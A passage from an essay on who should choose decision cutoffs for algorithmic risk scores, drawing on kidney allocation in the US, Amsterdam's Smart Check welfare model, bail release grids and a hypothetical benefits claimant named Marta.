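A New York hiring audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not detect a tool that marks down older people or anyone with a long absence for illness. A manager reviewing candidates one by one would probably miss this too, because she reads the applications near the top of the ranking, and rejected applicants don't know where they ranked. Adding age and disability to the audit would help, but it would still miss groups nobody thought to include. Many applicants also don't disclose a disability, and the missing data would make the impact ratio for disability uncertain.

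The Canadian officers can't correct the visa queue, because they never learn how the software classified an application. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, but an officer who keeps seeing simple applications in the slow tier can't recognise them as mistakes. Applicants notice delays but can't tell whether the software caused them. The immigration department could find out by sending a random sample of applications through the ordinary process without sorting them, then comparing their waiting times and decisions with those of sorted applications. The published assessment doesn't mention such a test.

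Marta's city could have used all three tools and still refused her claim. An impact assessment might have listed late documents as a risk if someone on the project team had once had to wait for a bank to unfreeze an account. An audit would have shown whether the software flagged women or migrants more often, and revalidation would have shown whether 63 in 100 claims like hers were still invalid. Even if every result had been good, hers would have been one of the 37 valid claims, and someone from the city would have needed to phone her to find that out.

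## Who should choose the cutoff

A threshold sets a tradeoff between two kinds of mistake. In the worked example for Marta's city, the strict cutoff wrongly refuses between five and six more people than the looser one for each wrong payment it prevents. Better data would make that figure more reliable, but it couldn't show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. That depends on how much worse it is for a claimant to lose her rent money than for the city to lose the same sum, which data scientists have no special knowledge of.

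### Cutoffs that nobody announced

In practice, whoever needs a cutoff to get the work done often sets it. The head of Marta's benefits department chose one by looking at the investigators' budget, Rotterdam's officials chose the top tenth, and an employer who leases hiring software may keep the vendor's setting.

When a dead person's kidney becomes available in the United States, software ranks the waiting patients, and a regional organ procurement organisation offers them the kidney in that order. Its staff sometimes abandon the order to save a kidney that is hard to place, but there is no standard threshold for doing so. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, studied donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. In 2020 staff typically abandoned the order for the second kidney at about position 393 on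 the list. By 2024 the median was position 28.

Yu (2026) reports in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that 22.6 percent of all transplanted kidneys from deceased donors were allocated out of order that year. Poor quality can't explain much of this, since both kidneys came from the same donor and one was accepted in the normal order. Recipients of the out-of-order kidney were more likely to have private insurance (29.1 percent, compared with 23.0 percent) and did not live significantly longer. Yu thinks each organisation may have its own threshold. Nobody announced a move from 393 to 28, so the skipped patients had no chance to object to it.

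### Ten years of argument about kidneys

The ranking that staff were skipping had a much more public origin, which David Robinson, co-founder of a technology and civil rights group, describes in his book *Voices in the Code*. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he traces the habit of consulting the public to Seattle in the 1960s, where a doctor had four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat. The doctor thought his profession had no special authority on ethics, so a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker chose whom to save. Critics objected that the committee had no clear rules and seemed to favour male breadwinners, and it soon closed.

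By 2003 the national kidney rules mostly favoured whoever had waited longest. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, describes the resulting waste, with some older recipients gaining only a few years of life while younger people outlived kidneys from older donors and went back on the list. In 2003 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the body that sets the rules, ordered a review. Public hearings followed, then forums in Dallas and St. Louis with patient groups and surgeons. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* reports that its kidney committee ran more than 50 simulations.

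The committee's chair, Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, showed the board what five of the designs would do:

| Design | Extra years of life gained per year | Share of transplants going to people aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Rank patients by years of life gained, and share kidneys nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| Rank patients by years of life gained | 25,794 | 29% |
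| Match by age, and give the best kidneys to those likely to live longest | 15,223 | 46% |
| Match by age | 14,044 | 45% |
| Give the best kidneys to those likely to live longest | 8,380 | 52% |

The early plan was to rank patients by the years of life they would gain. Robinson says this appealed to many doctors, who thought any year of life was worth as much as any other. At public meetings people called it unfair because it would shut out many older patients. He adds that it would have punished people for past lack of medical care, since kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among white Americans. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes a patient with an inherited kidney disease who argued that healthy habits had kept their kidneys working for longer, and that the plan would now penalise them for being older. OPTN says the plan was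 too complex, because a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next. Concerns about fairness and complexity probably both contributed to the decision to drop it.

The committee then considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped the idea after legal advice. Friedewald told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected: "We were told that could constitute age discrimination and be illegal". Legal advice, rather than a public weighing of the options, therefore eliminated the third and fourth rows of the table. If the simulations were right, the third would have gained about 6,800 more years of life annually than the remaining design, with a somewhat smaller share of kidneys going to older people.

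Under the surviving design, which took effect in 2014, the best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of adult patients with the longest expected survival. The prediction uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Age matters so much that, in Friedewald's figures, 97 percent of patients aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth and almost nobody over 55 was. The network told worried older patients that they would keep broad access, and it changed the allocation of the other four-fifths of kidneys much less. Still, people of 50 and over made up more than 60 percent of the waiting list, according to OPTN, and received 52 percent of the transplants in the simulation.

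Comments on the nearly finished proposal changed only details. Sixteen people commented on the survival prediction, some because it used age, and the committee left it as it was. Eight opposed giving patients credit for time on dialysis before they joined the list, but the committee kept the credit because limiting it would have hurt minority patients most. It did change a few technical points, such as a blood-test limit for certain transplants. The hearings and forums, held while the committee was still deciding what the system was for, seem to have mattered more.

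### What the consultation left out

The debate was mostly about how to rank people on the transplant waiting list, and much less about how they got onto it. Hospitals decide whom to accept, and federal regulators grade them on how their patients fare. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), a large study found a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients got a kidney.

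Geography also got little attention until 2017, when a New York woman who needed a lung sued because one from just across the state border would go to a New Jersey resident first. The network later replaced its fixed territories with a radius around the donor's hospital. In a proposed class action, plaintiffs now say that a race-adjusted formula hospitals used to measure kidney function made Black patients wait longer. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports the network operator's response that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. If the plaintiffs are right, a setting outside the rules that everyone debated caused much of the harm.

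The rules have kept changing. In October 2024 the network removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from its measure of kidney quality, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have fared worst under the 2014 design, and *Fixing a Mismatch* argues for aligning the ages of donors and recipients after all. Robinson still admires the process, and calls success in a democracy "a hot mess" that people can live with until they improve it.

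### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, and took nearly every precaution that experts recommend. It left out gender, nationality and postcodes, chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, assessed the effects on human rights, and published an entry in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. According to that entry, after the software flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

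The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from interest groups. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

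The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, does not list the cutoff of 0.56 among the council's main objections. Nor does it list the choice of how to measure fairness, which involved values just as much. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent of those with it, which looks like bias against foreigners. But of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the others, which looks like bias against the Dutch. City officials decided to equalise the first measure, reasoning that a needless investigation is a burden that every group should bear equally. That is a sensible argument, though the people who would bear the burden might have had their own views.

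A test in 2022 had also found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team reweighted old cases in the training data until the gap nearly disappeared, but this widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot, and nobody asked it to vote.

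In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than the caseworkers' method and was hardly better at finding the right cases. By contrast, the city reported fewer false positives and better performance, and called the bias results inconclusive. In both accounts, the city's main concern was that it couldn't rule out discrimination. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, and that raising it would easily have solved the excess of flags but not the bias.

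In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the model, recommended ending the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended it later that month. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

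openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role. The dates suggest a smaller one, because the alderman stopped the project 20 months after the Participation Council asked him to, and only once the pilot results were in. What worked was a test on real applications and a politician who would have had to defend the result. The Participation Council itself ceased to exist in 2024. The city also went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

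### Release grids and opinion surveys

Many American counties choose their bail cutoffs in a committee. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's Public Safety Assessment scores each arrested person from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and again for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a raised risk of violence. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials fill in a release matrix, a grid that turns each pair of scores into a recommendation, such as release without conditions or release with regular check-ins. Two neighbouring counties can therefore make different recommendations for the same person with the same scores. The grid fits on one page, so voters could read and debate it. But most of the committee's members work in the courts, and it may include nobody who has been jailed while awaiting trial.

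Garrett and Mitchell (2023) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans for *Error Aversions and Due Process* and found that most thought convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one were equally bad, although criminal law has long treated the first as much worse. If people also thought that wrongly refusing benefits and wrongly paying them were equally bad, the cost rule would put the cutoff at 0.5, and Marta's city would refuse more people than it does now. People may mind wrong payments less than wrongful acquittals, since a wrong payment doesn't free anyone dangerous. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that public participation would produce gentler settings.

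Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, had 502 online workers compare pairs of imperfect bail models. More of them wanted Black and white defendants to face equal false positive rates than equal accuracy, but many strongly preferred equal accuracy. A survey like this can measure the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality to favor.

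Who is consulted about a cutoff also matters, because a majority of taxpayers might choose one that will never be applied to them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who depend on benefits fundamentally reject AI in welfare decisions, and that offering them a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

### Objections to asking the public

Few people take part in public comment. The kidney network received 264 comments on its 2011 ideas, and 92,696 people were on the waiting list in 2012. Even if each comment had come from a different patient, that would be fewer than three in a thousand. Low turnout is a serious problem if the comments count as votes, but it matters less if they are meant to raise arguments, because one patient was enough to explain how a rule could punish good habits. A city that wants a representative answer could pay a randomly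 chosen group of residents to spend a few days on the question, or set up the client panels that Bovens and Zouridis proposed.

Those who do take part often belong to organised groups. OPTN (2011) found that transplant professionals and their organisations were more likely than patients and the public to favour its ideas. The American Society of Nephrology (2011), which represents kidney specialists, wrote that its foremost concern was getting "the maximum benefit to society" from the available kidneys. Yet the design that came closest to that aim was not adopted. Professionals had strong influence in this case, but public forums and published forecasts helped the other side make its case.

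People don't need to understand survival models to have an opinion on the five rows of Friedewald's table, so technical difficulty is a weaker objection than it seems. Marta's city could publish a similar table showing how many valid claims would be refused and how many invalid claims paid at three or four cutoffs, though it would first have to investigate a random sample of claims to get the numbers. Robinson points out the danger that whoever simplifies the choice gains power over it, since people can't ask for an option that the experts left out of the table. He therefore likes the kidney system's use of a separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, to analyse the results.

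The objection that best fits Amsterdam is that consultation can be for show. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", where an organisation involves people without giving them influence and may use their time and knowledge for its own ends. The Participation Council told the city not to build the model. The city built it anyway, using the council's comments to improve it, and could then say with some truth that it had listened.

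A veto would solve that problem, but it would also let fifteen people block a tool that might have spared other applicants a needless investigation, while the caseworkers' own biases went unexamined. Green's requirement of public approval suggests a middle course, in which the elected council would have had to vote before the pilot, after receiving the Participation Council's advice and a written answer from the officials. The project might still have gone ahead, but councillors would have had to explain why.

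### Legislators, regulators, judges and experts

Legislators can choose a cutoff themselves, as Kentucky's did for bail. They answer to voters, unlike officials in a benefits department, but they are slow and often prefer vagueness. Congress said that organs should go to patients on "medical criteria", and Robinson notes that such criteria can't decide between two patients who would both benefit. A legislature could instead set only the relative weight of the two errors, for example by declaring that a wrong refusal counts as four times as bad as a wrong payment. The cost rule would then put the cutoff at 0.8, and the agency's technicians would keep the scores calibrated.

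Regulators act faster and have the data, but they can also skip public debate. The transplant network spent ten years consulting on its kidney rules, but it recently changed its lung rules by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months (OPTN, 2026). Patient groups, including the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), wrote to ask how it had reached the decision. According to their letter, the network's own modelling showed that giving more weight to efficient travel and less to blood type and short stature would lead to more deaths among the patients who are hardest to match.

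Judges are good at ruling options out. The threat of an age discrimination claim was enough to end age matching, and a lawsuit drew attention to geography after years of consultation had failed to do so. But a judge who strikes down a cutoff of 0.60 because it harms a protected group has no obvious basis for choosing between 0.70 and 0.80.

Expert panels forecast the consequences of each option better than anyone else, but they are less reliable at judging whether to go ahead. The official and professional bodies that Amsterdam consulted approved Smart Check, while the strongest early objections came from benefit recipients and their advocates. Experts should probably publish the options, the people affected should criticise them in public, and an elected body should choose. This process would be too slow for every setting in every system, so a city would have to reserve it for decisions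 that can take away people's income, home or liberty.

### Review under a cutoff that people chose

If Marta's city does all this and the council votes for 0.8, Marta's claim goes through without anyone opening it, and the investigators have more time for the rest. Claimants who score above 0.8 also can no longer argue that the cutoff was one manager's guess. They are in the same position as Carmen Campbell, who could argue about her own back but not about how many jobs existed in the country.

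Yet some claims above 0.8 are still valid, and a claimant with a frozen bank account who scores 0.85 needs an investigator as much as Marta did. A well-chosen cutoff reduces the number of reviews and the need to reargue the cutoff in each one, but human review is still necessary, and Amsterdam always planned to keep it.

A publicly chosen rule raises a new problem for reviewers, because their exceptions can undo it. Staff who placed more than a fifth of kidneys out of order were judging case by case, but together they replaced part of a ranking that had taken a decade to agree on. The federal government now runs a dashboard that shows how often this happens. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives the figure as 19 percent of deceased-donor transplants of all organs in 2024, and 15.2 percent of allocations in June 2025. OPTN (2026) describes draft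 plans for a faster route with its own eligibility thresholds, routine audits and time-stamped electronic offers. By April 2026, OPTN was reporting early signs that staff skipped patients less often than in 2025, which it attributed to closer oversight.

Marta's city could limit the reasons a reviewer can use to approve a claim. An investigator would be allowed to approve a claim that scores 0.85 because the bank confirms that it froze the account. She would not be allowed to approve every claim between 0.80 and 0.85 because she thinks the council was too harsh. If she keeps finding good excuses in that range, she should be able to send the files to the councillors, who can vote on the cutoff again.
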